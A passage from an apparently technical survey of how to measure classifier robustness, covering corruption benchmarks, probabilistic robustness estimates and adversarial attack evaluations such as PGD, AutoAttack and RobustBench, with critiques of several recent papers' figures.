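Suppose model A misclassifies 10% of clean images and 40% of foggy ones, model B misclassifies 35% and 45%, and the baseline misclassifies 45% and 80%. A has the lower corruption error, 50 against 56, but B has the lower relative corruption error, 29 against 86. An operator should still choose A because it makes fewer mistakes in both conditions. The relative score is useful mainly for identifying the source of an improvement. From AlexNet to ResNet, the mean corruption error (mCE) fell steadily while the relative score got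 slightly worse, so the gains came from better overall accuracy.

Current models score far better. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper on Meta's image model of that name, compares several large models, each with a simple classifier trained on top:

| Model | Accuracy on clean ImageNet | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
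| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |
| Franca | 84.8% | 40.0 |

Models with similar accuracy on clean images can now have different corruption errors, whereas in 2019 their corruption errors were also similar. PEcore and SigLIP 2, for example, differ by 0.2 points in accuracy but by 7.3 in mCE. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of models that answer questions about pictures, in which robustness to 14 corruptions correlated only weakly with accuracy.

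These scores are harder to compare with those from 2019. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to test models on corruptions the models had not seen in training, and their own networks had trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. The newer models trained on much larger collections, which probably contain many blurred and heavily compressed pictures.

The score also weights all 15 corruptions and all five severities equally. Unless the user reweights the results to match real conditions of use, frost counts as much as JPEG compression, even for a camera in a desert. The highest severity may not be a fair test. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves it out because the damage often hides the object.

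### The flip rate

Accuracy under corruption can hide instability, because new mistakes and new correct answers cancel out. If corruption makes 30 of 1,000 correct answers wrong and 35 wrong answers correct, accuracy rises slightly although at least 65 answers have changed. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with 19 corruptions and found that mild corruption could raise accuracy while making the models' probabilities for the possible answers less trustworthy.

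The flip probability counts the changes themselves. Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, for example by sliding it sideways one pixel at a time. For m sequences of n frames,

$$FP = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x^{(i)}_j) \neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answer changes from one frame to the next and 0 if it does not. Three changes in a sequence of 31 frames give a flip probability of 10%. Frames with random noise have no natural order, so the formula compares each of them with the clean first frame instead.

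The flip rate is the model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate averages this over ten types of change. A flip rate of 50% therefore means that the model flips half as often as AlexNet, not that it flips in every second frame.

Counting flips requires no labels, so an operator can do it on raw footage from the field. But the measure reflects consistency regardless of accuracy, so a model that gives every image the same label gets a perfect score of zero. A low flip count is also weak evidence of security. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, made predictions substantially more stable under common changes.

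Many systems use an image model's embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the picture, as input to another program instead of using a class label. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) measures how embeddings respond to ordinary edits such as compression and contrast changes. Six large models from OpenAI and Meta were generally not robust across nine types of edit, and the paper's robustness scores could predict how much performance would suffer in later tasks.

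### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a prediction stays correct when the perturbation is random. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, define it for an input x with correct label y as

$$PR(x, y, \omega) = P_{\delta \sim \omega}\left[f(x + \delta) = y\right]$$

where ω is the distribution of the perturbation δ. The linear classifier's probabilistic robustness under noise of 0.2 is 97.7%. Averaging over inputs gives a score for the whole model. (Randomized smoothing also adds random noise, but uses it to build a new classifier with provable robustness.)

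For a deep network there is no simple formula, so testers sample. Suppose a tester adds noise to an input 1,000 times and sees 23 failures. The estimated failure rate is 2.3%, but another 1,000 draws would give a slightly different figure. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of failure rates that fit the result. Its upper limit is the rate p at which k or fewer failures in n independent draws would occur only 2.5% of the time:

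$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.025$$

The lower limit is the failure rate at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% probability. For 23 failures in 1,000 draws, the 95% interval runs from 1.5% to 3.4%.

Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that is easier to calculate:

$$\hat{p} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed failure rate. The margin of error here is 4.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0 to 6.6%. It is valid but wide, because the formula ignores the fact that counts of rare events vary less than counts of common ones.

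Both intervals require independent draws, a condition that is easy to break. Suppose a tester tries 100 random perturbations on each of 100 images, and two images fail under every perturbation while the rest never fail. Treating this as 200 failures in 10,000 draws gives an interval of 1.7% to 2.3%. But the sample contains only 100 independent images, and two failures in 100 give an interval of 0.2% to 7.0%.

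### Estimating rare failures

If none of n draws fails, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. So a thousand draws without a failure show only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million draws without a failure, or about 1.5 trillion with Hoeffding's inequality instead of the exact limit.

Multi-level splitting can reduce this work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trace the method to a 1951 study of particle transmission, and report that Webb and colleagues used it in 2019 in the first formal work on probabilistic robustness. A typical version works as follows:

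1. Draw random perturbations and compute the model's margin for each.
2. Keep the tenth of the draws with the smallest margins, and use the largest margin among them as a cut-off.
3. Make small random changes to the surviving draws, in a way that preserves the noise distribution, and reject any change that takes the margin back above the cut-off.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with lower cut-offs until the margin reaches zero.
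5. Multiply the fractions that survived each stage.

If one tenth of the draws survive each of six stages, the failure probability is one in a million. Estimating that probability to within about 10% takes about 100 million draws with ordinary sampling. Splitting takes about 32,000 in the ideal case, and more in practice because the altered draws resemble the ones they came from.

The method relies on the margin shrinking gradually as inputs approach a failure. If the model fails in a tiny region where the margin drops abruptly, the stages may never reach it, and the estimate will then be much too low.

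### Tower robustness

Some researchers use "probabilistic robustness" for the share of inputs whose failure rate is no higher than a tolerance κ, which is a different quantity. The choice of κ can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model fails on 9% of the perturbations of every input, while another fails on all perturbations of 5% of inputs and on none for the rest. At κ = 10%, the first model scores 100% and the second 95%, even though the second is correct more often on average (95% versus 91%).

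Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, propose to report that average, which they call tower robustness:

$$TR = P\left[f(x') = y\right]$$

Here x is a random input from the data, and x′ is a random point within distance ε of x. The tests draw x′ uniformly from this neighbourhood. The name comes from the tower law of probability, by which averaging within each neighbourhood and then across inputs gives the overall average.

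Mu and Lim estimate it in two steps. For each input, an exact binomial test checks whether the failure rate is at most κ, with a chance of error of at most α. They then convert the share q of inputs that pass into limits on tower robustness:

$$(1-\kappa)\,\frac{q-\alpha}{1+\alpha} \;<\; TR \;<\; 1-\kappa+\frac{\kappa q}{1-\alpha}$$

The exact test avoids an approximation that can be misleading when failures are rare, but it needs enough draws. With a tolerance of 1% and a 5% chance of error, an input with no failures needs 299 draws to pass, so no input can pass with only 30.

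The limits are loose. At the default settings of κ = α = 0.1, a model whose inputs all pass gets a lower limit of 74% and an upper limit above 100%. Part of the looseness comes from a sign error in the derivation. Correcting it changes the denominator from 1 + α to 1 − α and raises the lower limit to 90%. Mu and Lim report a lower limit of over 90.6% for one CIFAR-10 model, so they must have used stricter settings than the defaults.

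A simpler and better method would be to draw one random perturbation for each of 10,000 test images and count the correct answers. If 9,500 are correct, the Clopper–Pearson interval for tower robustness is 94.6% to 95.4%. This method doesn't need κ or a separate test of each image.

The best model in Mu and Lim's comparison was trained against the worst portion of random perturbations. Standard adversarial training reached slightly over 80%, and a model trained to make robustness easy to prove had one of the lowest scores. Mu and Lim's lower limit guarantees only an average over uniform noise, although they describe it as a guarantee of adversarial robustness. Perturbations from attackers and faulty sensors are not uniformly distributed.

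### Robustness curves for tabular data

Tables of measurements need a different noise scale for each column, since an error of 5 means one thing for age and another for cholesterol. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, set the noise in each numerical column to σ times that column's own standard deviation. They treat the model as a black box and measure its mean squared error, or a similar score for classifiers, on noisy copies of the data. Their robustness measure θ is the smallest value that the error stays below with 95% probability:

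$$\theta = \min\{t : P(MSE_{\sigma} \le t) \ge 0.95\}$$

A robustness curve plots θ, divided by the error without noise, against σ. Levene and Harris fit each curve with a Gompertz function, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. The fit gives a "knee", the noise level below which the error grows slowly. The fits were very close for all five data sets they tried.

They also derive a robustness index to compare the curves, ranging from 0 to 1, where higher means more robust. The table shows this index and the growth in error when noise affects every numerical value. The last column comes from their fitted curves.

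| Data set | Robustness index | σ at which θ is twice the noise-free error | θ at σ = 1, as a multiple of the noise-free error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 0.99 | 0.05 | 94 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.66 | 0.07 | 52 |
| Breast cancer | 0.40 | 0.30 | 5.2 |
| Heart disease | 0.28 | Above 1 | 1.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.17 | 0.15 | 29 |

The data set with the best index also has by far the largest growth in error. The index rescales every curve to the same height before comparing them, so it measures how late the error rises but not how much. This makes it a poor guide to which model will handle noise best. The multiples by which error grows are also hard to compare, because the two data sets at the top have only 31 rows each, and Levene and Harris tested those models on the same data used to train them, where the noise-free error is likely to be unusually low.

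To choose between models for the same task, it makes more sense to compare θ itself at the noise level expected in use. Dividing by the noise-free error can penalise accuracy, because a model whose error rises from 1 to 4 gets a worse ratio than one whose error rises from 10 to 20.

The method assumes independent Gaussian errors in the numerical columns and no errors in the categorical ones. Levene and Harris leave categories unchanged because changing a patient's recorded sex, for example, would change the meaning of the record. That is reasonable for small measurement errors, but hospital staff also enter wrong codes. In the heart disease data, 19 of the 28 inputs are categorical and received no noise, which may partly explain the model's apparent stability.

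### Unknown noise distributions

An operator may know roughly how large the disturbances are but not how they are distributed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose non-parametric probabilistic robustness for this case. It is the lowest probabilistic robustness over a whole set of allowed distributions:

$$NPPR(x, y) = \inf_{\omega \in \mathcal{P}} P_{\delta \sim \omega}\left[f(x + \delta) = y\right]$$

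where "inf" means the greatest lower limit and 𝒫 is the set of distributions, all within a fixed perturbation budget. To estimate it, a small neural network learns a mixture of several Gaussian distributions that makes the classifier fail as often as possible. The method then draws perturbations from this mixture and applies them to test images that the classifier normally gets right.

For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, the results were:

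| Perturbation | Share of answers that stay correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3% |
| Learned mixture | 76.3% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks | 0.0% |

The same model can receive very different scores under the same perturbation budget, depending on how the tester chooses the perturbations. If the score is the worst case over every possible distribution within that budget, one of those distributions always picks the most harmful change, so the score equals robustness to an attacker. It differs from that only if the user has a reason to exclude such distributions.

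The estimate may be higher than the true minimum because the search can miss worse distributions, although Wang, Zhang and colleagues call it conservative and it is lower than the scores for ordinary noise. The main results use 50 rounds of search. In a small test with a single Gaussian, increasing the number of rounds from 100 to 500 cut the score from 50% to 34%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also prove that letting the noise depend on the image cannot raise the true minimum. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, however, the estimate rose from 73% to 84%, which suggests that the search stopped well above the minimum.

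The budget is another weakness, because a score for perturbations of up to 16/255 doesn't cover blur, which can change pixels near a sharp edge by far more. Under mild motion blur, only 74% of the ResNet-18's answers were correct, slightly below the supposedly conservative figure of 76%. On Tiny ImageNet, another set of small photographs, 34% were correct, compared with a supposedly conservative 53%.

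### Realistic changes beyond noise

Some natural changes are hard to describe as noise. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to alter one feature of a scene while keeping the rest. The tester first writes a requirement, for example that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The system then changes features that should make no difference, looks for common factors among the failures, and explores those factors in more detail.

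In tests, a driving model consistently failed when the vehicle ahead was repainted blue, green or teal, or replaced with a truck. The method also identified dust storms as a cause of failure for a model that detects large rocks in images from NASA's Mars rovers, although the available data contained no dust storms. Adding pixel noise to the existing images would have been very unlikely to reveal either problem.

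The method assumes that the generator leaves everything else unchanged. If it also moves the car or covers the rock, the model's answer may be correct for the new picture, so someone needs to check the images. The method also doesn't estimate how likely the failures are, because the generator produces dust storms on request rather than at the rate they occur on Mars.

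## Security measured by running attacks

An attacker searches for a harmful change rather than waiting for one to occur by chance, so the most direct way to measure a model's security is to run such a search and count how often it succeeds. A search can fail because no harmful change exists within the limits of the test or because the search was too weak to find one, and the score is the same in both cases.

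### Minimum perturbation, robust accuracy and attack success rate

An image's minimum perturbation is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it. Suppose a test set has ten images, and the model misclassifies one of them even without an attack. That image has a minimum perturbation of 0. The other nine have minimum perturbations of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15, measured in the L-infinity norm in units of 1/255 (one step of an 8-bit pixel value).

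Once the tester picks a budget, they can also compute robust accuracy and the attack success rate. At a budget of 8, robust accuracy is 40%, because four of the ten images have a minimum perturbation larger than 8. The attack success rate depends on which images the tester counts. The attack succeeds on five of the nine images that the model originally classified correctly, or 56%, but a tester who attacks all ten images and counts every wrong answer would report 60%.

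All of these figures assume that the attacker finds the smallest harmful change every time.

### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on image classifiers build on projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its L-infinity version as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

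where S is the set of allowed changes, α is the step size, θ stands for the model's parameters and Π is the projection that brings the result back within the budget. The attack works as follows:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that is now too far from its original value. With a budget of 0.03, a pixel that started at 0.50 and has reached 0.54 goes back to 0.53.
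5. Repeat, often for 10 to 100 steps, and perhaps start again from other random points.

The attack behind the panda photograph is PGD with a single step as long as the whole budget. Extra steps help when the slope changes along the way. Suppose that changing one input by δ leaves a margin of 4(δ − 0.5)² − 0.2. The margin starts at 0.8 and is negative only when δ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. With a budget of 1, the one-step attack fails because it jumps to δ = 1, where the margin is also 0.8. PGD with steps of 0.2 succeeds on its second step, but PGD with ten steps of 0.02 fails because it only reaches δ = 0.2.

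Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find points with much higher loss, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks, although they accepted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, whose robust accuracy fell only from 47% to 44% under stronger attacks by other researchers. It has held up much less well for many later defences.

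### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives two reasons why PGD can fail to break a fragile model. First, PGD uses a fixed step size, which strongly affects the result and which the tester has to guess. Second, it usually uses the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to zero when a model is very confident, as it did for the ballot readers.

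Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps twice as long as the budget and checks its progress at intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, and then continues from the best point so far. Croce and Hein also propose a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits:

$$DLR = \frac{r - c}{s_1 - s_3}$$

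Here c is the logit of the correct class, r is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the others have 4 and 1, the loss is −6/9, or −0.67. Multiplying all three logits by 100 does not change the loss. The loss is positive only if the model gives a wrong answer.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, with settings that stay the same for every model:

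- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that aims at a chosen wrong class, run for nine such classes.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest harmful change instead of the worst change within a budget.
- Square Attack, a random search of up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had recommended taking the best attack for each image, because different attacks often succeed on different images. If two attacks each break 40 of 100 images, with 20 in common, robust accuracy is 60% against either attack alone and 40% against the two combined.

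Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published papers on defences. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. For one defence for handwritten digits, robust accuracy fell from 64% to zero. None of the four attacks was reliable alone. Compared with the best attack on the same model, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss overstated robust accuracy by up to 89 points, Square Attack by up to 70, FAB by up to 59 and Auto-PGD with the new loss by up to 12.

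### A weak attack looks like a strong defence

A single model's measured accuracy can vary widely depending on the attack. k-Winners-Take-All is a network design that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The table shows how many CIFAR-10 images one such network still classified correctly under different attacks, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The last figure is from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, and the others are from Croce and Hein.

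| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.3% |
| FAB | 79.3% |
| The defence's own paper | 52.4% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 40.0% |
| Auto-PGD, new loss | 32.3% |
| Square Attack | 20.4% |
| All of AutoAttack | 18.5% |
| Auto-PGD plus 30 restarts of Square Attack | 7.4% |

A tester who ran only FAB would have concluded that the network was perfectly robust, because the attack did not change the network's answer on any image. Every figure in the table is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but a tester cannot tell from the higher figures alone that they are far too high.

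The best test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues explain that standard attacks are not enough because they were tuned and tested on earlier defences, and so may well work badly on a new one. Most researchers who propose defences now know this, but their own adaptive attacks are often too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, all of which their developers had evaluated with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

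*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that uses techniques from existing adaptive attacks to search for attacks tuned to each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3% and 51% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did, and on the rest it did about as well or better. Because people invented those techniques for earlier defences, a person may still need to work out how to attack a defence that fails in a new way.

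### The leaderboard

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on each model and also accepts stronger results from outside. RobustBench describes the two as complementary, partly because developers may adapt new defences to AutoAttack itself. The ranking therefore uses the best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest figure that any accepted attack has produced. These are some of the entries for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, as of April 2026:

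| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 16 | WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| 79 | Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
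| 99 | An ordinary network with no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, examines how robustness grows with model size and with the amount and quality of training data. It produced the leading network, which was trained using 300 million synthetic images. More than a quarter of the test images still have a known adversarial example that differs from the original by an amount people can barely see.

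The second entry shows how a defence can appear to help when it doesn't. MeanSparse is an add-on that removes small variations in a trained network's internal signals. Under AutoAttack, it seems to raise the leading network's robust accuracy by 1.6 points. A version of Auto-PGD that approximates the gradient through the add-on lowers the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. The same thing happened when the add-on's developers applied it to two other networks, including the leader on CIFAR-100. For that network with MeanSparse, RobustBench lists 44.78% under AutoAttack but at most 42.25% overall, against 42.66% for the original. A similarly tailored attack might also lower the leaders' own figures, so the comparison doesn't prove that MeanSparse does harm, but these results give no good evidence that it makes the networks more secure.

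*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names the MeanSparse network as the most robust because of its 75.28%, but that figure comes from the wrong column of the leaderboard. The paper is mainly about the loss of clean accuracy in defended models, which robust accuracy does not measure. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard have an average robust accuracy of 53.4%. Their average clean accuracy is 87.5%, which is 12 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap is due to the ordinary classifier's better architecture. Compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, the defended models lose about 7.6 points. If attacks are rare, the extra everyday mistakes may outweigh the attacks that the defence prevents.

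### Why one budget is not enough

The leaderboard's budget of 8/255 is a convention, and a different budget can change the order. Suppose two models have the following accuracy under attack:

| Budget (in units of 1/255) | 0 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| Model B | 85% | 65% | 40% |

A is more accurate at a budget of 8, but B is twice as accurate at 16. With straight lines between the points, the two robustness–perturbation curves cross at a budget of 9.6.

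A tester can compare the areas under the curves instead of choosing a single budget, but must still decide where the curves end. Up to a budget of 16, the area for A is 8 × (90 + 70)/2 + 8 × (70 + 20)/2 = 1,000 and the area for B is 600 + 420 = 1,020, so B is slightly ahead. Up to 12, A is ahead, with 870 to B's 835. The area also counts every budget equally, so an operator with good reason to think that attackers cannot exceed 8 should ignore it and choose A.

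If the curve continues until accuracy reaches zero, the area under it equals the average minimum perturbation, because each image adds to the curve's height until the budget reaches that image's minimum perturbation. For the ten images at the start of this section, the area is 63/10 = 6.3.

### Minimum-norm attacks and the attack frontier

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build a complete evaluation on such curves. Running AutoAttack at dozens of budgets would be slow, so they use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest harmful change to each input. If attack a finds a harmful change of size d_a(x) for input x, the model's curve over a data set D is

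$$\rho_a(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[d_a(x) > \epsilon\right]$$

Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change that fools the model, so a single run covers all budgets. For example, a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD shrinks the allowed radius after each success, expands it after each failure, and records the smallest change that worked.

The pool contains seven attack methods, which together cover the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. Many run from several random starting points or target particular wrong classes. For each image, Scionis and colleagues take the smallest harmful change found by any attack in the pool. These minima form a curve called the attack frontier, which is the lowest estimate of robust accuracy that the pool can produce.

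The Attack Optimality Index compares one attack's curve with the frontier:

$$AOI(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{min} - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{min} - A_{a^*}}$$

where ρ(0) is clean accuracy, ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, A_a is the area under the attack's curve up to that budget, and A_a* is the area under the frontier. Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and the frontier reaches zero at a budget of 10. A useless attack would leave a rectangle of area 900. If the frontier has an area of 400 and the attack has 450, the index is 450/500, or 90%.

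Running the whole pool on every new model would take a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues assemble smaller ensembles with a greedy algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average index most per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. It produces ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each an extension of the one before.

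### Comparison with AutoAttack

The experiments cover 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. With 12,000 queries, the results on those 13 were:

| | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack's average optimality index | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| The new ensemble's average index | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
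| Models where the new ensemble's index is at least as high | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Models where it is at least as strong at the standard budget | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Average robust accuracy at that budget, relative to AutoAttack | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. Under L2, the new ensemble is clearly better than AutoAttack. At the standard budget, 4,000 queries were enough for it to match or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models. AutoAttack used between 372 and 7,006 queries there, because it stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds. Under L-infinity, the norm used by the best-known leaderboard, AutoAttack remains marginally stronger at the standard budget.

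The optimality index probably overstates the new ensembles' advantage over AutoAttack somewhat. The ensembles' attacks come from the pool that defines the frontier, but AutoAttack's do not, so the frontier stays where it is even if AutoAttack finds a smaller harmful change than anything in the pool. AutoAttack also tests only one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, they overstate the area under it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Comparing robust accuracies at the standard budget avoids both problems and still shows an advantage for the ensembles, though a smaller one.

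### The defence frontier and changes of rank

To rank models, Scionis and colleagues turn the idea around. For each image, they take the largest minimum perturbation that any model in the group achieves. The curve of these maxima is the defence frontier, and a model's Defense Optimality Index is its own area divided by the frontier's:

$$DOI(f) = \frac{A_f}{A_{def}}$$

Suppose model P has minimum perturbations of 4 and 10 on a set of two images, and model Q has 8 and 2. The frontier is 8 and 10, with an average of 9, so P scores 7/9 (78%) and Q scores 5/9 (56%).

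The index and the standard test rank different models first. On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, a model labelled C4 has a robust accuracy of 67.9% at 8/255, compared with 66.7% for C6, but C6 ranks first on the index with 87.7% to C4's 83.8%. C4's lead at 8/255 is 12 images out of 1,000, so a different sample might have reversed it.

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places across the budgets, and under L-infinity all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some movement is inevitable, because the ranking at a tiny budget is close to a ranking by clean accuracy, and at a very large budget the models classify so few images correctly that small differences decide the order. Still, a model's rank at one budget is a poor guide to its rank at others.

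The choice of norm matters even more. C6 ranks first under L-infinity but 13th, 14th and 16th under L0, L1 and L2. At the standard L1 budget of 12, its robust accuracy is only 7.8%. C10 and C11 share an architecture, but C10 was trained against L-infinity changes and C11 against L2 changes. C11 ranks first under L2 and 12th under L-infinity, while C10 ranks 13th under L2 and ninth under L-infinity.

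Both indices depend on the pool. Adding a better attack moves the attack frontier and lowers the optimality index of every attack that doesn't match it. Adding a better model lowers the other models' defence scores but cannot change their order, because each score is the model's average minimum perturbation divided by a number that is the same for all models. Adding a third model with minimum perturbations of 12 and 12 to the small example lowers P to 58% and Q to 42%. A new attack can reorder the models, however, because it may find much smaller perturbations for one than for another.

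The most serious limitation is that every attack in the pool uses gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, was the most damaging part of AutoAttack against the k-Winners-Take-All network, and the pool contains no similar attack. An attack can therefore have an optimality index of 100% and still be far from the true minimum.

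The ensembles make it possible to reject a candidate model before the full attack has run. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so if the candidate's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the current model's curve after 12,000, the other 8,000 queries are unnecessary. This reasoning assumes that the current model's curve is accurate, but that curve is also only an upper bound, which a better attack could lower.

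### The Robustness Index and tabular data

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, apply the area under the curve to network defence. Their Robustness Index is the average accuracy over all budgets up to a maximum:

$$RI = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{max}} \int_0^{\epsilon_{max}} Acc(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

Models A and B above would score 62.5% and 63.75%. Rajhans and Khawarey trained small neural networks to recognise phishing websites from 30 features and malicious network traffic from 42, then attacked them with L-infinity budgets of up to 0.3. The phishing classifier had a clean accuracy of 91%, and its Robustness Index was 0.62 under the one-step attack and 0.76 under PGD. The traffic classifier's Robustness Index was 0.69 under the one-step attack and 0.73 under PGD.

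PGD is normally the stronger attack, so it should have produced the lower scores. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute its higher scores to the way projection interacts with the rescaled features. A simpler explanation, and probably the right one, is that their PGD attack was weak. It took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1, even when the budget was 0.3, whereas the one-step attack always used the full budget.

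Another reported figure, the traffic classifier's Robustness Index of 0.92 under PGD after adversarial training, cannot be right if accuracy falls under attack. The index averages accuracy over a curve that starts at the clean accuracy, so it cannot exceed that value, which is 0.73. Under the one-step attack, the index improves from 0.67 to 0.78, which is also too high. The phishing classifier's corresponding rise from 0.61 to 0.71 is possible, since its clean accuracy is 0.89.

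A norm may also fail to describe real attacks on such data. Rajhans and Khawarey rescale each column by its standard deviation, so a budget of 0.3 lets every feature move by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They accept that attackers may not be able to change each feature independently, but argue that many of the sensitive features are aggregates that attackers can influence indirectly. They therefore describe the threat model as a realistic upper bound on what attackers can do.

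The budget doesn't seem to be an upper bound on what an attacker can change. For example, a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a page contains an insecure form, is stored as zeros and ones. The standard deviation of such a column is at most 0.5, so changing a yes to a no moves the feature by at least two standard deviations, far outside the budget. An attacker can easily make this change by fixing the form. The budget also allows changes that no attacker could make, such as removing a fraction of a dash from a web address, or changing the number of bytes in a connection without changing the related averages. A classifier could therefore pass this test and still be easy to fool, or fail it only on records that could not exist.

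A better test would let the attacker edit the web page or the traffic itself, check that the phishing or intrusion still works, and then recompute the features. The budget would limit the attacker's actions, such as the number of edits, rather than the distance between rows of a table.

### What a fixed set of attacks can show

*Auto-ART* lists eight assumptions behind published robustness results and rates two of them as high-risk. One is that a fixed set of attacks represents safety. The leaderboard evidence is against this, since AutoAttack overstated the robust accuracy of the neural ODE network by seven points and showed an improvement for MeanSparse that disappeared. A fixed set can still show that a model is insecure, because an adversarial example is valid however crude the attack that found it. It also gives a fair minimum standard, which is how Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack.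 It cannot support a claim that a model will resist an attacker who has studied the model.

The other high-risk assumption is that average robustness is close to the worst case. *Auto-ART* tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard with several kinds of change, including L1, L2 and L-infinity. Average robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower than under L-infinity alone, and accuracy under the worst kind of change was 23.5 points lower. The paper's abstract presents 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, but that gap is 11.2 points. The size of these drops depends on the budgets, because there is no common scale for matching an L1 budget to an L-infinity budget of 8/255. This is partly why C6's drop, from 66.7% to 7.8%, is much larger.

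Some of the remaining assumptions concern how testers use the attacks:

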